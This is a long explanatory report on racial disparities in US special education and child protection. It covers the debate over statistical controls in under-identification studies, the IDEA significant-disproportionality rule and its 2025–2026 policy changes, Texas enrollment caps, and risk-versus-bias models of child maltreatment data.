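Even though schools treat children with the same need the same way, a researcher who compares children with equally low scores will find that schools serve 69% of the white children and only 36% of the Black children. The odds ratio is 0.25, lower than most of the ones Morgan reported in 2015.

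If the other low scorers do have a disability, then by the same figures schools are missing nearly two-thirds of the Black children who need help and less than a third of the white children. Neither the test scores nor the special education files show which account is right.

Controlling for family background would remove the false gap if poor teaching followed family income exactly, because equally poor Black and white children would then be equally likely to score low for lack of teaching. But suppose that, among equally poor children without a disability, 15% of Black children and 10% of white children score low for this reason. With 100 disabled children per 1,000 in each group, schools would serve 43% of the low-scoring Black children and 53% of the low-scoring white children, so the control would shrink the false gap but not remove it.

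### Two ways to choose the wrong controls

Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish (2025), in *The Correlated Proxy Problem*, use a driving test to illustrate the general issue. Suppose a boys' school teaches driving and a girls' school does not, so a boy passes the test and a girl fails. The test reflects an earlier inequality without adding to it. If the two drive equally well but the examiner marks girls more harshly, the test itself adds to the inequality. To find out which has happened, a researcher should compare boys and girls who drive equally well, controlling only for driving ability.

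*Omitted-variable bias* occurs if the researcher leaves out driving skill, which makes the fair test look biased against women. *Included-variable bias* is the opposite mistake. Suppose the examiner also takes marks off anyone who arrives in a small car, and women more often drive small cars. Car size has nothing to do with driving well, so a researcher who controls for it will hide some of the unfairness.

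Test scores contain information about disability, which the comparison should include, and about the quality of a child's schooling, which it should leave out under the exclusionary clause. They are hard to use as a control because a researcher cannot separate the two.

### What the usual regression assumes

Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish (2026), in *IDEA-Aligned Estimates of Racial Disproportionality in Special Education versus Conventional Approaches*, turn this objection into algebra. They start by defining the quantity that researchers want. Let Y be 1 if a child has an individualized education program and 0 if not. Let B be 1 for a Black child and 0 for a white child. Let D be the child's true need, which they define as learning difficulties that the exclusionary factors do not explain. The target is the racial difference among children with the same need:

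τ(d) = E[Y | B = 1, D = d] − E[Y | B = 0, D = d].

If researchers could observe need, a simple regression would estimate it:

Y = γ₀ + γ₁B + γ₂D + u.

Here γ₁ equals τ, provided that the linear form is right and that the error u is unrelated to race among children with the same need. The authors call this the oracle regression, because it requires knowledge that nobody has. Most studies use test scores (A) and socioeconomic status (S) in place of need:

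Y = α₀ + α₁B + α₂S + α₃A + ε.

Morgan and others interpret a negative α₁ as under-identification. To see when that is correct, write need as the best linear prediction from scores and socioeconomic status, plus whatever the prediction gets wrong:

D = λ₀ + λ_A A + λ_S S + r.

If the oracle regression holds, the difference between the usual estimate and the right one is

α₁ − γ₁ = γ₂ × Cov(B̃, r) / Var(B̃),

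where B̃ is the part of B that scores and socioeconomic status do not predict. The estimate is therefore wrong whenever the errors in predicting need differ by race among children with the same scores and background.

The low-scorer example has errors of this kind. If the other low scorers only lack teaching, 200 of the 425 low scorers have a disability, so a prediction from scores alone gives each of them a 47% chance of having one. The actual rate is 36% for the Black children and 69% for the white children. The prediction is therefore 11 points too high for the Black children and 22 points too low for the white children, and these errors appear in the regression as unequal treatment by schools.

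For the bias to be zero, r must be unrelated to race once scores and socioeconomic status are the same. Souto-Maior and colleagues show what this implies for Black and white children at one level of socioeconomic status, s:

E[D | B = 1, S = s] − E[D | B = 0, S = s] = λ_A × (E[A | B = 1, S = s] − E[A | B = 0, S = s]).

In words, any gap in test scores that remains between Black and white children of the same socioeconomic status must come entirely from a gap in need, not from worse teaching, poorer schools or anything else the clause excludes.

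The remaining gap is large. The paper collects estimates from several studies, including Hu and Morgan (2024). In that study's fifth-grade data, the gap between Black and white children was 0.82 standard deviations in math and 0.64 in reading. Controlling for a broad set of family characteristics reduced the gaps to 0.50 and 0.33, or 61% and 52% of their original size.

Disability alone is unlikely to explain the remaining reading gap of 0.33 standard deviations. Children with disabilities score about 1.2 standard deviations below other children in reading, so the share of children with a disability would have to be about 28 percentage points higher among Black children than among white children of similar background. The paper gives an even higher figure, 47 points, but that figure comes from treating a gap that the paper's own table reports in years of education as if it were in standard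 deviations. In 2022–23, 18.9% of Black students and 15.6% of white students received special education, a difference of only 3.3 points. That comparison is not quite fair to Morgan, since the true difference in need would be larger if schools were missing Black children with disabilities, but they would have to be missing a very large number to bring the difference to 28 points.

So the assumption in its exact form is almost certainly false. Black children may still be under-identified, because a regression can exaggerate a real gap, so it matters how large the exaggeration is.

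### How large the error could be

To estimate the size, Souto-Maior and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the right answer. Each run had 20,000 simulated students, of whom 25% were Black and 15% had a special education need. Need was equally common among Black and white students and unrelated to socioeconomic status. The chance of getting special education depended only on need, so the correct racial difference was zero. Black students had lower socioeconomic status on average, and their opportunity to learn was about half a standard deviation worse than that of white students with the same status.

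Across 500 runs, the usual regression gave an average difference of about −3 percentage points. It found under-identification where none existed.

When the settings were varied one at a time, the false gap was about 2 to 4 points in the more realistic ranges. It almost disappeared if socioeconomic status captured nearly all of the racial difference in opportunity. It also shrank if disability had little effect on test scores, or if the scores were very noisy, because controlling for scores then had less effect. Changing the size of the socioeconomic gap made little difference, since the regression already controls for socioeconomic status.

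Souto-Maior and colleagues conclude that the bias is large enough to explain all of the under-identification that earlier studies reported. Their simulations support a weaker claim. The published special education gaps that the paper lists for comparison, including one from the Florida birth-certificate study in Education Next, come from models that don't control for prior achievement, so bias from controlling for achievement cannot explain them. In the simulated world, a study that controlled only for socioeconomic status would find no gap.

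The Florida estimate could still be wrong because it takes the way schools treat white children as the standard. If schools wrongly classify some disadvantaged white children as disabled when they are only behind in their schoolwork, the model will predict too many classifications for Black children.

If special education in the simulated world went to exactly the students with a need, the baseline settings would imply an odds ratio of about 0.78 for Black students after the usual adjustments. Morgan's 2015 estimates for Black children were lower, ranging from 0.23 to 0.43. The mechanism can produce ratios that low, as the 0.25 in the low-scorer example shows, but only if teaching differs more, or disability affects scores more, than in the baseline. How much of Morgan's result is an artifact therefore depends on how unequal the teaching is among children of similar family background, which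 nobody has measured well.

*A Critical Appraisal of the Evidence on Racial Disproportionality in Special Education* objects to both the controls and the data, and the two objections are connected because a weaker measure of family background leaves more of the difference in teaching in the test scores. Morgan's 2017 study measured family resources only by whether a child qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, so on this point it is weaker than his smaller 2015 study.

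### Why standard robustness checks miss the problem

Researchers often ask how important a missing control would have to be to change their result. An *E-value* is the minimum strength of association, as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured factor would need with both race and special education to reduce the estimated gap to zero. Morgan applied this check to his own field in 2021. The economist Emily Oster developed another check, which compares the estimate before and after adding the observed controls. The result, δ, is how strong the unobserved factors would have to be, relative to the observed ones, to reduce the gap to zero. Researchers usually find a δ above 1 reassuring.

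Both methods assume that the existing controls belong in the regression. In the simulations, where the true gap was zero, the E-value tended to be highest in the runs with the most bias, because a more biased estimate is further from zero. An unmeasured factor would have to be stronger to bring it back to zero, so the estimate looks more robust. Oster's δ was a little above 3 at the baseline settings and much higher in some others, with no consistent relation to the amount of bias.

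The criticism is stronger against Oster's method than against E-values. The simulated E-values were only about 1.2 to 1.45, so a fairly weak unmeasured factor could remove the gap, and a careful reader would not find them reassuring. Unequal opportunity to learn is such a factor. In the simulation, a researcher who could measure it perfectly and add it to the regression would get the right answer. The same mistake can therefore be described as including a contaminated control or as omitting the variable that would correct for the contamination.

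### Disability that poverty causes

Dropping test scores and family background from the comparison brings back omitted-variable bias. Penn State reports that Morgan defends these controls partly because poverty can cause real disabilities through lead exposure, low birth weight and other risks. A child who was born very early or swallowed lead paint as a toddler may have lasting trouble with memory or attention that good teaching alone will not fix.

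Suppose 150 of 1,000 Black children and 100 of 1,000 white children have a disability. Schools provide special education to all 100 white children with disabilities but only 120 of the 150 Black children. In the raw figures, 12% of Black children and 10% of white children are in special education, so Black children look over-represented. An agency that pushed schools to close this gap would be taking services from Black children, who already get too few.

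Suppose again that, among children without a disability, bad teaching causes low scores for 20% of Black children and 5% of white children. Schools then serve 120 of 320 low-scoring Black children (38%) and 100 of 145 low-scoring white children (69%). Comparing low-scoring children gets the direction of the gap right but overstates its size as 31 points, when the true gap among children with a disability is 20 points. The raw comparison misidentifies the group that schools are failing.

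Whittaker and Ortiz write that the field generally agrees that no race or ethnicity is more likely than another to have a learning disability. The simulations make a similar assumption about need in general. This assumption is a version of "we're all equal", and it is doubtful if "need" includes the effects of lead exposure and premature birth. Whittaker and Ortiz themselves report that children in poverty are more likely to have adverse experiences such as abuse or neglect, and that children with four or more of these are more likely to be identified with learning or behavior problems. The Census Bureau's *School-Based Disability Identification Varies by Student Family Income* also allows that needs caused by poverty may explain part of the higher rate of special education among poor students.

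Souto-Maior and colleagues accept that poverty can cause disability, and argue that this makes their estimate of the bias cautious. In an appendix, they let need depend on socioeconomic status, which the simulated researcher measures with error, and find that the false under-identification grows. But their reported results assume that need is *more* common in better-off families. If poverty raises need instead, an imperfect measure of family background will miss some of the extra need among Black children, which pushes the estimate toward over-representation. This second error could partly cancel the false under-identification, or it could be larger and hide real neglect.

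It is also legally unclear whether a child whose memory was damaged by lead reads poorly primarily because of a disability or because of economic disadvantage. Souto-Maior and colleagues treat the damage as need, but a strict evaluator might read the clause differently and refuse to find a learning disability. The question does not arise in this form for other categories, such as intellectual disability, because the general rule does not exclude poverty. The paper's target nevertheless covers all of special education and treats economic disadvantage as an exclusion throughout. Its argument is strongest for learning disabilities, and for other categories it has to rest mainly on unequal teaching.

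The critique shows that the usual regressions do not prove under-identification, but it does not show that Black children get as much special education as they need. Souto-Maior and colleagues consider modest under-identification, equal treatment and over-identification all still possible.

### Morgan's answer so far

Morgan does not appear to have responded to the algebraic argument in print. In *The Disproportionality Series Part 1*, Waitoller (2026) interviewed him about his critics in January 2026, a month before the latest version of that argument came out. Morgan defended comparing similarly situated children and argued that little evidence supports sweeping claims of systemic bias.

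He defends the controls most fully in the 2025 interview with the Learning Disabilities Association of America. He describes a standard test for unequal treatment, which researchers also use to study policing and school suspensions. They compare people who are alike in the characteristics most relevant to the decision. For learning disabilities, that means achievement, and for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, it means attention and behavior. He points out that a child qualifies for special education only if a disability harms the child's performance at school, and that achievement is the strongest predictor of who gets classified.

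This is a good reason to think that achievement belongs in the comparison somewhere, but it does not answer the objection that children can have the same score for different reasons. A control can predict classification well without measuring need, since schools may be wrongly classifying children who are behind for reasons other than a disability.

Morgan's newer work on children with very low reading scores bears more directly on the disputed gap. In that work, family background, early academic skills, and *executive functions* such as working memory and impulse control fully accounted for the racial differences in reading difficulties. Poor elementary schools cannot have caused a gap that already existed at the start of kindergarten, and weak working memory looks more like a disability than a lack of teaching. But early academic skills also depend on what children have had a chance to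 learn, and the exclusionary clause covers disadvantage at home as well as at school. The share of Black children with reading difficulties rose from about 14% in kindergarten to about 20% in fifth grade. Worse teaching could explain that rise, but so could some reading disabilities becoming visible only when the texts get harder.

Better measures of need would narrow the range of possible answers. Souto-Maior and colleagues suggest combining developmental assessments from early childhood, clinical diagnoses, and ratings of behavior, so that test scores are not the only proxy for disability. A related method, which researchers have also applied to police stops, first estimates how far each person meets the relevant standard and then controls for that estimate alone. But someone must still choose the outcome used to estimate need, and if that outcome is a school's past classifications, the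 estimate will reproduce any mistakes the school made.

Experiments avoid the need to choose controls because the researcher writes the child's history and changes only the apparent race. Besides Fish's study of teachers, the paper cites an audit by Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik that tested how school principals responded to inquiries from families. The results were consistent with principals being less responsive to Black families seeking support for a child with a disability. Disputes about test scores don't weaken this evidence of unequal treatment, but it covers only an early step and cannot show which children end up with services.

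## The United States rule on racial disproportionality in special education

Federal law requires states to act on racial disparities in special education even though researchers disagree about their cause. A 2016 regulation under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), known as Equity in IDEA, prescribes how states must measure these disparities. It sets a fairness target and imposes financial consequences on school districts that stray too far from it. The regulation was written for human decisions, but a district that used software to choose which children to evaluate would also have to meet the target.

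### How a state flags a district

Under eCFR's *§ 300.647 Determining significant disproportionality*, a state calculates each district's risk ratios in 14 categories. Seven categories cover the identification of children as having any disability or one of six particular disabilities, such as autism and emotional disturbance. Two cover placement in separate classes or schools, and five cover suspensions and other disciplinary removals. The state does this for each of seven racial and ethnic groups, so a district can have up to 98 ratios.

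Suppose a district enrolls 500 Black children and 2,000 other children, and has classified 20 children in each group as having an emotional disturbance. The risk is 4% for Black children and 1% for the others, so the risk ratio is 4.0.

Each state sets its own threshold for the ratio, which must be "reasonable". *Special Education Policy Memo SY2026-2027 — 2* (Camacho, 2026) gives Massachusetts's threshold as 3.0, and the Ohio Department of Education's *Disproportionality Overview* gives Ohio's as 3.5. The example district exceeds both. A state may wait until a district has been over the threshold for three years, and it may spare a district that is making reasonable progress.

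States can also skip very small groups, where one or two children could change the ratio a lot. Massachusetts used to calculate a ratio if at least six children in a group had the outcome in question, and it raised the minimum to ten for 2026–27. A district with nine Black children classified as having an emotional disturbance will no longer get a ratio for them.

A flagged district must review its policies, publish any changes, and set aside 15% of its main federal special education grant for early help that is meant to address the causes of the disparity. K-12 Dive, an education news site, notes that the money can support all students, including those at risk of needing special education.

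The ratio uses raw counts and does not adjust for poverty, health or achievement. In algorithmic fairness terms, the rule is a loose form of demographic parity. At a threshold of 3.0, schools can classify one group at three times the rate of the others without consequence. The highest national ratio for special education overall was 1.7 in 2016, so the rule mostly flags unusual districts and particular categories. K-12 Dive reports that the number of flagged districts doubled between 2018–19 and 2020–21, but only to about 5% of all districts.

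### What the trigger rewards

The district in the example could bring its ratio down to 3.0 by withdrawing the classification from five Black children, or to 2.96 by classifying seven more children from other groups. It could also move some of the Black children into another category, such as "other health impairment", which has its own ratio. All of these changes count as progress under the formula, regardless of what the children need.

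If the district had wrongly classified ten of the 20 Black children, withdrawing five classifications could correct half of its errors, provided that it chose five of those ten. But if all 20 have an emotional disturbance and the district has missed another ten Black children who do too, withdrawing five classifications would raise the number of missed children from ten to 15. If the district instead classified the ten it had missed, the ratio would rise to 6.0, and the district would look worse even though it had served every Black child who needed help.

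The rule is also poor at detecting when districts fail to identify children with disabilities. If emotional disturbance were three times as common among Black children as among other children, and a district classified 1% of every group, the ratio would be 1.0 and nobody would have to investigate. A state could still notice the problem indirectly, because white children are one of the seven groups and a district can exceed the threshold for them. Daniel Losen, one of Morgan's critics, told K-12 Dive that some districts have found disproportionality affecting white students. But a threshold of 3.0 would miss most under-identification of the size that Morgan describes.

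Critics of the rule see the incentive as a quota. The America First Policy Institute's *Getting DEI out of IDEA* calls in its subtitle for an end to "racial quotas in special education". It objects that newly flagged districts moved 15% of their funding to services meant to reduce identification. Morgan told K-12 Dive that his team has repeatedly failed to find the over-identification that would justify the rule.

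Defenders reply that the rule does not tell a district how many children to classify. Camacho's memo states that flagging a district only begins a review and is not a finding that the district broke the law. A companion section of the regulations adds that the rule does not permit a district to neglect its duty to find and serve every eligible child. *A Small Change in Special Ed. Rules Could Affect Equity, Accountability* (Blad, 2025) quotes Denise Marshall, who heads the Council of Parent Attorneys and Advocates, comparing the rule to a "check engine light".

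The defenders are right about the law, since no child's eligibility depends on a ratio. But a flagged district has to set aside the 15% even if its review finds that it classified every child correctly, so it has a reason to lower the ratio that has nothing to do with accuracy. The pressure is moderate, because the district keeps the money and loses only some control over how to spend it.

*Federal Oversight of Racial Disproportionality in Special Education* (Turner and Jackson, 2026), a review of the research, found no conclusive evidence that the federal rule alone has reduced disparities nationally. That is disappointing for the rule's supporters, but it also counts against the fear that the rule has pushed large numbers of minority children out of special education, since that should have reduced the disparities. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. Turner and Jackson report that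 federal inspections found that Indiana had no reasonable standard for judging progress and that Idaho could not tell whether improper practices had caused its disparities.

### A rule under repeated challenge

Congress added the 15% requirement in 2004 but let each state define "significant disproportionality". In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the results. Blad reports that states had required only 356 of more than 13,000 districts to set money aside in 2010–11. Louisiana had 73 of them, and 21 states had none. Nebraska, one of the 21, flagged a district only if its schools identified students in one group at three times the rate of other groups for two years in a row.

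The Obama administration responded in 2016 by requiring all states to use a standard calculation. States still set their own thresholds, so they can be as lenient as Nebraska was. Massachusetts now uses the same threshold and looks at three years of data.

In 2018 the first Trump administration postponed the rule for two years. Education Secretary Betsy DeVos argued that the rule would lead to racial quotas, and the Department of Education drew on Morgan's studies. The Council of Parent Attorneys and Advocates sued. In March 2019 a federal judge struck down the delay because the Department had not adequately explained it, and the rule was back in force by April. The court was reviewing the Department's reasoning, so its decision did not settle whether schools over-identify minority children.

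The second Trump administration began by proposing, in August 2025, that states no longer report changes in their methods on their annual applications for federal special education money. The U.S. Department of Education made the proposal again in January 2026, arguing that it would reduce the burden on states. The California Attorney General (2026) objected in a multistate letter in February. States would still have to calculate the ratios, but a coalition of education groups pointed out, in comments that Blad quotes, that the public could not tell whether a change in the results came from better practice or a new formula. Massachusetts's new minimum of ten children, for example, could reduce the number of flagged districts without any change in how schools treat children.

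The administration then announced that it would change the rule itself. The U.S. Department of Education's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* says that the Department intends to amend the 2016 regulation, including the standard method. In July 2026, K-12 Dive reported that the Department planned to publish its proposal in August. No proposal appears to have come out by early December, and Massachusetts was still applying the existing rule in September. If the Department repealed the regulation, the 2004 law would still require states to look for significant disproportionality, but they might again be free to define it as they liked.

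The Department of Education has handed much of the work to other agencies. According to AP's *Trump ramps up Education Department's dismantling*, the administration announced that the Department of Health and Human Services would oversee special education and the Department of Justice would enforce civil rights in schools.

### The repeal of the disparate-impact rules

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a separate and broader law, forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. For decades the Department of Education's Title VI regulations also covered *disparate impact*, where a policy harms one racial group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended it. *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (U.S. Department of Education, 2026) removed liability for disparate impact in July 2026. The Department will now pursue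 only intentional discrimination under Title VI.

In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Education argued that the old provisions let demographic data alone prove a violation and so pushed schools into "racial balancing". That overstates how the provisions worked in at least some cases. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the Department's civil rights office under Obama and Biden, said the office sometimes investigated a disparity in discipline and concluded that the impact was not unjustified (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*). Lhamon and other critics also argue that enforcement will weaken because intent is harder to prove. Civil rights groups object that the Department skipped the usual public comment period.

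The repeal did not remove the special education rule, which rests on a different law. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund explains in *Department of Education Discipline Guidance Will Harm Disabled Students of Color* that states must still identify and address significant racial disproportionality in how schools discipline children with disabilities. But the Department's instructions to districts are now hard to reconcile. A district with a high risk ratio for suspensions has to address the disparity, while K-12 Dive reports that the Department told schools in an August 2026 letter to "stop racial balancing" in discipline. A district could comply with both instructions by changing a policy for every student, such as ending suspensions for minor misconduct, but not by treating a Black student more leniently than a white student for the same offense.

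The change also affects schools that use software to recommend children for evaluation. A program that never receives a child's race can still recommend one group far more often than another, because other facts in the file are related to race. Federal officials could challenge a school's use of such a program under the old regulations without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. They now need evidence of intent, which will usually be hard to find when a district has only bought and used a product.

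In December 2026 the Department withdrew 118 guidance documents, which explain how it interprets the law but don't have the force of a regulation. One addressed AI bias in schools (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). Another explained how schools could investigate racial disparities without breaking Title VI (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). The disproportionality rule is a regulation, so withdrawing guidance cannot repeal it, but the withdrawal can leave districts less sure how to respond when a state flags them.

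### Texas tried two kinds of limit

Whether a district should worry more about overlooking children who need special education or about classifying too many depends on how classification affects a child. Texas offers unusually direct evidence because the state pressed districts to classify fewer children, and researchers could track the children affected.

In 2004 the Texas Education Agency began scoring districts on the share of their students in special education, giving the best score to those at or below 8.5%. Many districts were well above that. Over the next decade, the share of Texas students in special education fell by roughly a third. The state dropped the target after the Houston Chronicle exposed it in 2016, and in 2018 the U.S. Department of Education found that Texas had failed in its duty to identify children with disabilities.

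In *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education* (2021), the economists Briana Ballis and Katelyn Heath compared districts that had started far above the 8.5% cap with districts that had started closer to it. The districts that started further above the cap removed more students from special education, and their students later did worse. Ballis and Heath estimate that losing special education because of the cap made a student about 52 percentage points less likely to finish high school and 38 points less likely to enroll in college.

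These enormous effects apply only to the students whom the cap pushed out, and they are calculated on the assumption that all of the harm came from their removal. If districts under pressure also cut services for students who stayed in special education, the estimate is too high. Even if the effect were much smaller, withdrawing services from such students would be a serious mistake.

Texas also scored districts on whether Black and Hispanic students made up a larger share of special education than of total enrollment. In a second paper, *Direct and Spillover Effects of Limiting Minority Student Access to Special Education* (2021), Ballis and Heath studied these limits separately from the overall cap. The limit on Black over-representation led to small gains in high school completion and college attainment for Black students, whether they were in special or general education.

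The two results can both be true. The overall cap applied to any district that classified many children, including districts where nearly all of those children needed help. The limit on Black enrollment put pressure only on districts where Black students were over-represented, and some of these may have been classifying Black children who did not benefit. The Florida study of birth certificates found a similar split between mostly white schools and schools with few white students. But Black students in general education also gained, so removal from special education can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps teachers came to expect more of Black students generally, or districts improved ordinary teaching to reduce referrals.

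The federal rule resembles the second Texas limit more than the first because it applies to a difference between groups and sets no overall number, which gives its defenders some support. But the second Texas limit was set at roughly proportional enrollment, while a federal threshold of 3.0 does not affect most districts, so the federal rule may do less good as well as less harm.

### Services, labels and separate classrooms

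The evidence from test scores is less dramatic than the evidence from the Texas cap. In *The Effects of Special Education on the Academic Performance of Students with Learning Disabilities*, Schwartz, Hopkins and Stiefel (2021) followed New York City students before and after schools classified them as having learning disabilities. Their scores improved after classification, with the largest gains among students who entered special education in the early grades.

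Morgan, Frisco, Farkas and Hibel (2010) reached a more negative conclusion in *A Propensity Score Matching Analysis of the Effects of Special Education Services*. They used the national kindergarten survey that Morgan later used to study under-identification, and matched children in special education with similar children who were not. The children in special education did no better in reading or math, and worse on some measures. The one benefit was a small improvement in learning-related behavior, such as paying attention and persisting with a task.

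The matching study compares children who look similar in a survey, but a teacher may have referred one of them because of a problem the survey did not record. The study may therefore make special education look worse than it is, even useless or harmful. The New York study avoids this problem by following the same child over time. However, schools tend to refer children when they are doing especially badly, and some of them would have recovered anyway, so this study may make special education look better than it is.

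The matching study still poses a problem for Morgan's wider argument. If special education does little for the average child who receives it, failing to identify a child does less harm than his warnings about under-identification suggest. He could reply that some children benefit a great deal even if the average benefit is small, and the effects of the Texas cap suggest that such children exist.

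Classification also brings a label. In *Stigma of a Label* (2013), the sociologist Dara Shifrer compared high school students labeled as having learning disabilities to unlabeled students with similar achievement and behavior. Teachers and parents expected the labeled students to go less far in education. Some of this difference may reflect real difficulties that the survey missed, but if the label itself lowers expectations, a wrongly classified child faces those lower expectations while receiving services the child does not need.

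A child in special education may also be placed in a separate classroom. Turner and Jackson report that in one of the states Grindal and colleagues studied, among students who were not from low-income families, the estimated chance of placement in a largely separate classroom was 16.2% for Black students and 10.3% for white students. Separate classrooms cut children off from their peers, but the evidence that they harm learning is weaker than many advocates assume. A systematic review by Dalgaard and colleagues (2022) for the Campbell Collaboration found that teaching children with special needs in ordinary classrooms made little difference to their achievement on average.

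The harm of missing a child also depends on what help is available without a classification. Many schools use *response to intervention*, in which teachers give struggling children extra help in stages and watch their progress before deciding whether they have a disability. Turner and Jackson describe a study of Oregon in which this approach reduced special education enrollment and raised Black students' reading scores. But they also describe a multi-state study in which adopting it increased the number of children identified with learning disabilities, possibly more so for non-white children. A child who is not classified may still get good help in a school where the approach works as it did in Oregon, but may get none in other schools.

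All this makes it hard to defend one threshold for every category. Failing to help a child who needs it with reading is probably worse than helping a child who could have managed without it. But wrongly labeling a boy as emotionally disturbed and moving him to a separate classroom could easily be worse than waiting a few months to see how he does. The federal rule already lets a state set a different threshold for each category, so a state could tolerate a higher ratio for learning disabilities than for emotional disturbance or separate placement, although Massachusetts uses 3.0 for both.

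## Child protection: higher risk or biased decisions

Child protection agencies in the United States investigate reports of child abuse or neglect and can ask a court to place a child in foster care. As in special education, errors in either direction can do great harm, because wrongly removing a child breaks up a family and wrongly leaving a child at home may expose the child to further abuse.

Child protection files give researchers a kind of evidence that they lack in special education. Most children stay at home after an investigation, and the files show whether the agency investigates them again. This is some evidence, though imperfect, of whether leaving them at home was safe.

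### The gap at each stage

A case usually starts with a call to a state hotline, often from a teacher or a police officer. A *screener* decides whether the call needs an investigation. If it does, an investigator visits the family and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation (*substantiation*) and whether to recommend foster care. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in Michigan, where screeners pass on about 60% of calls. Investigators substantiate about a quarter of the cases they receive and place about 3.5% of the children in foster care, where they stay for 17 months on average.

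Baron and colleagues cite national estimates that 53% of Black children and 28% of white children go through at least one child protection investigation before they turn 18, and that 10% of Black children and 5% of white children spend time in foster care. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *What is the cause of racial disparity in child welfare?* (2023), Black children made up 14% of all children and 20% of those entering foster care in 2020.

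Most of the national gap already exists when the investigation starts. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement* (Drake, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used federal data on reports that agencies accepted between 2005 and 2019, and found that the rate for Black children was slightly less than twice the rate for white children. In Michigan, screeners widen the gap a little, referring 63% of calls about Black children and 58% of calls about white children for investigation.

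Once a child has been reported, the national gaps are much smaller, and researchers disagree even about their direction. In Drake and colleagues' figures, agencies substantiated reports and placed children in foster care slightly more often for Black children than for white children until about 2011, and slightly less often after that. The team then adjusted for the child's age and sex, the type of maltreatment, who made the report, and the typical income of families of the child's race in the county. After these adjustments, the odds of substantiation for Black children in 2017 were 0.82 times those for white children, and the odds of placement were 0.78 times those for white children.

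Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, used the same federal data system for 2008 to 2020 and found the opposite. Agencies placed 6.9% of the Black children they investigated in foster care, compared with 5.8% of the white children, and the Black rate was still higher in 2020. Two likely reasons for the different results are that the studies cover somewhat different states and years and that they count different children as Black. Drake's team counted only non-Hispanic children with no other race listed, while Baron's team counted every child listed as Black, including Hispanic and multiracial children.

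A lower substantiation rate for Black children would not rule out bias at the reporting stage. If teachers and neighbors report Black families on weaker grounds, investigators will substantiate a smaller share of those reports.

### The risk model and the bias model

The social work researcher Brett Drake has spent more than a decade testing whether higher risk can explain the gap. *Racial Bias in Child Protection?* (Drake, Jolley and colleagues, 2011) presents the two main explanations as diagrams.

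In the *risk model*, Black families are more exposed to poverty and other risks, which lead to more maltreatment and therefore more official cases.

In the *bias model*, as in the risk model, minority families are exposed to more risk and have a higher official rate of maltreatment. But in the bias model, protective factors in these families, such as support from relatives, offset the extra risk, so maltreatment is equally common in every group. The official rates differ in this model because reporters and agencies are biased. The bias model is close to the "we're all equal" worldview, and the risk model is close to "what you see is what you get".

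The bias model drew support from the National Incidence Studies, federal surveys that tried to count all maltreatment, including unreported cases. Readers took the first three to show similar rates across races. The fourth, published in 2010, estimated 49.6 cases per 1,000 Black children and 28.6 per 1,000 white children, a ratio of 1.73. Drake's team did not treat even this survey as a reliable measure of the true rates, because its estimates by race have wide margins of error and much of its data is missing.

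NCCPR (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns against unnecessary foster placement, concedes that the third survey was flawed and that the fourth did not repeat its result. But it denies that the case for widespread racism in child welfare depends mainly on the third survey.

### Comparing maltreatment with infant deaths

Because there is no reliable count of actual maltreatment, Drake's team looked for harms that share its causes but that child protection workers do not record, mainly infant mortality. Poverty raises the risk of both infant death and neglect, and caseworker bias cannot inflate the count of infant deaths. A racial gap in substantiated maltreatment much larger than the gaps in these other harms would support the bias model, while similar gaps would support the risk model.

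The table shows some of the ratios that Drake's 2011 study calculated from national data for 2005 to 2008. Each ratio is the minority group's rate divided by the rate among white people.

| Measure | Black/white | Hispanic/white |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 2.87 | 2.70 |
| Infant mortality | 2.37 | 1.05 |
| Low birth weight | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Infant homicide by maltreatment | 2.40 | not available |
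| Substantiated maltreatment, all types | 1.84 | 1.13 |
| Substantiated physical abuse | 2.46 | 1.01 |
| Substantiated neglect | 1.82 | 1.13 |

Among Black children, the ratio for substantiated maltreatment was lower than the ratios for infant mortality and low birth weight. The Hispanic figures make the comparison more persuasive. Hispanic families were nearly as poor as Black families, but their rates of infant mortality and substantiated maltreatment were about the same as those of white families. The official maltreatment figures therefore tracked other harms to children more closely than they tracked poverty.

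Drake and colleagues repeated the comparison for each year from 2005 to 2019, using reports instead of substantiated cases. The Black–white ratio for reports was below the ratios for child poverty, single parenthood, teenage births and lack of a high school degree, which ranged from 2.0 to about 3.0. It was also below the ratios for infant mortality, homicide, very premature birth and very low birth weight, and similar to the ratio for accidental death. The ratio for deaths that agencies attributed to maltreatment was slightly over 2.5.

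The comparison with poverty is weaker evidence than it looks, because maltreatment also occurs in families that are not poor. In the 2011 figures, 24.7% of Black people and 8.6% of white people were below the poverty line. Even if maltreatment were five times as common in poor families as in others, this difference would make it only 1.48 times as common among Black children as among white children. An official ratio of 1.84 would then be higher than poverty rates alone would predict, even though it is far below the poverty ratio of 2.87. Poor Black families may also face deeper poverty and more dangerous neighborhoods than poor white families, which would raise the expected ratio.

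Infant mortality is a better benchmark because it measures harm, not just exposure to a risk. But the method assumes that racial differences in maltreatment are about as large as racial differences in infant death. In a 2011 study, Drake acknowledges that this may look like a leap but calls it "a leap worth taking". If the true ratio for maltreatment were 1.5, the official ratio of 1.84 would mean that agencies substantiated about 23% too many cases among Black children, relative to white children.

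### Objections from Dettlaff and others

Social work researchers Alan Dettlaff and Reiko Boyd argue in *Racial Disproportionality and Disparities in the Child Welfare System* (2020) that bias and need are not separate explanations, because the causes of disparities inside and outside the agencies share a root in structural and institutional racism. In the roundtable summary *New Frames for Persisting Problems* (2022), they and three colleagues also object to statistical controls that discount racial bias and to treating agency files as the best available evidence.

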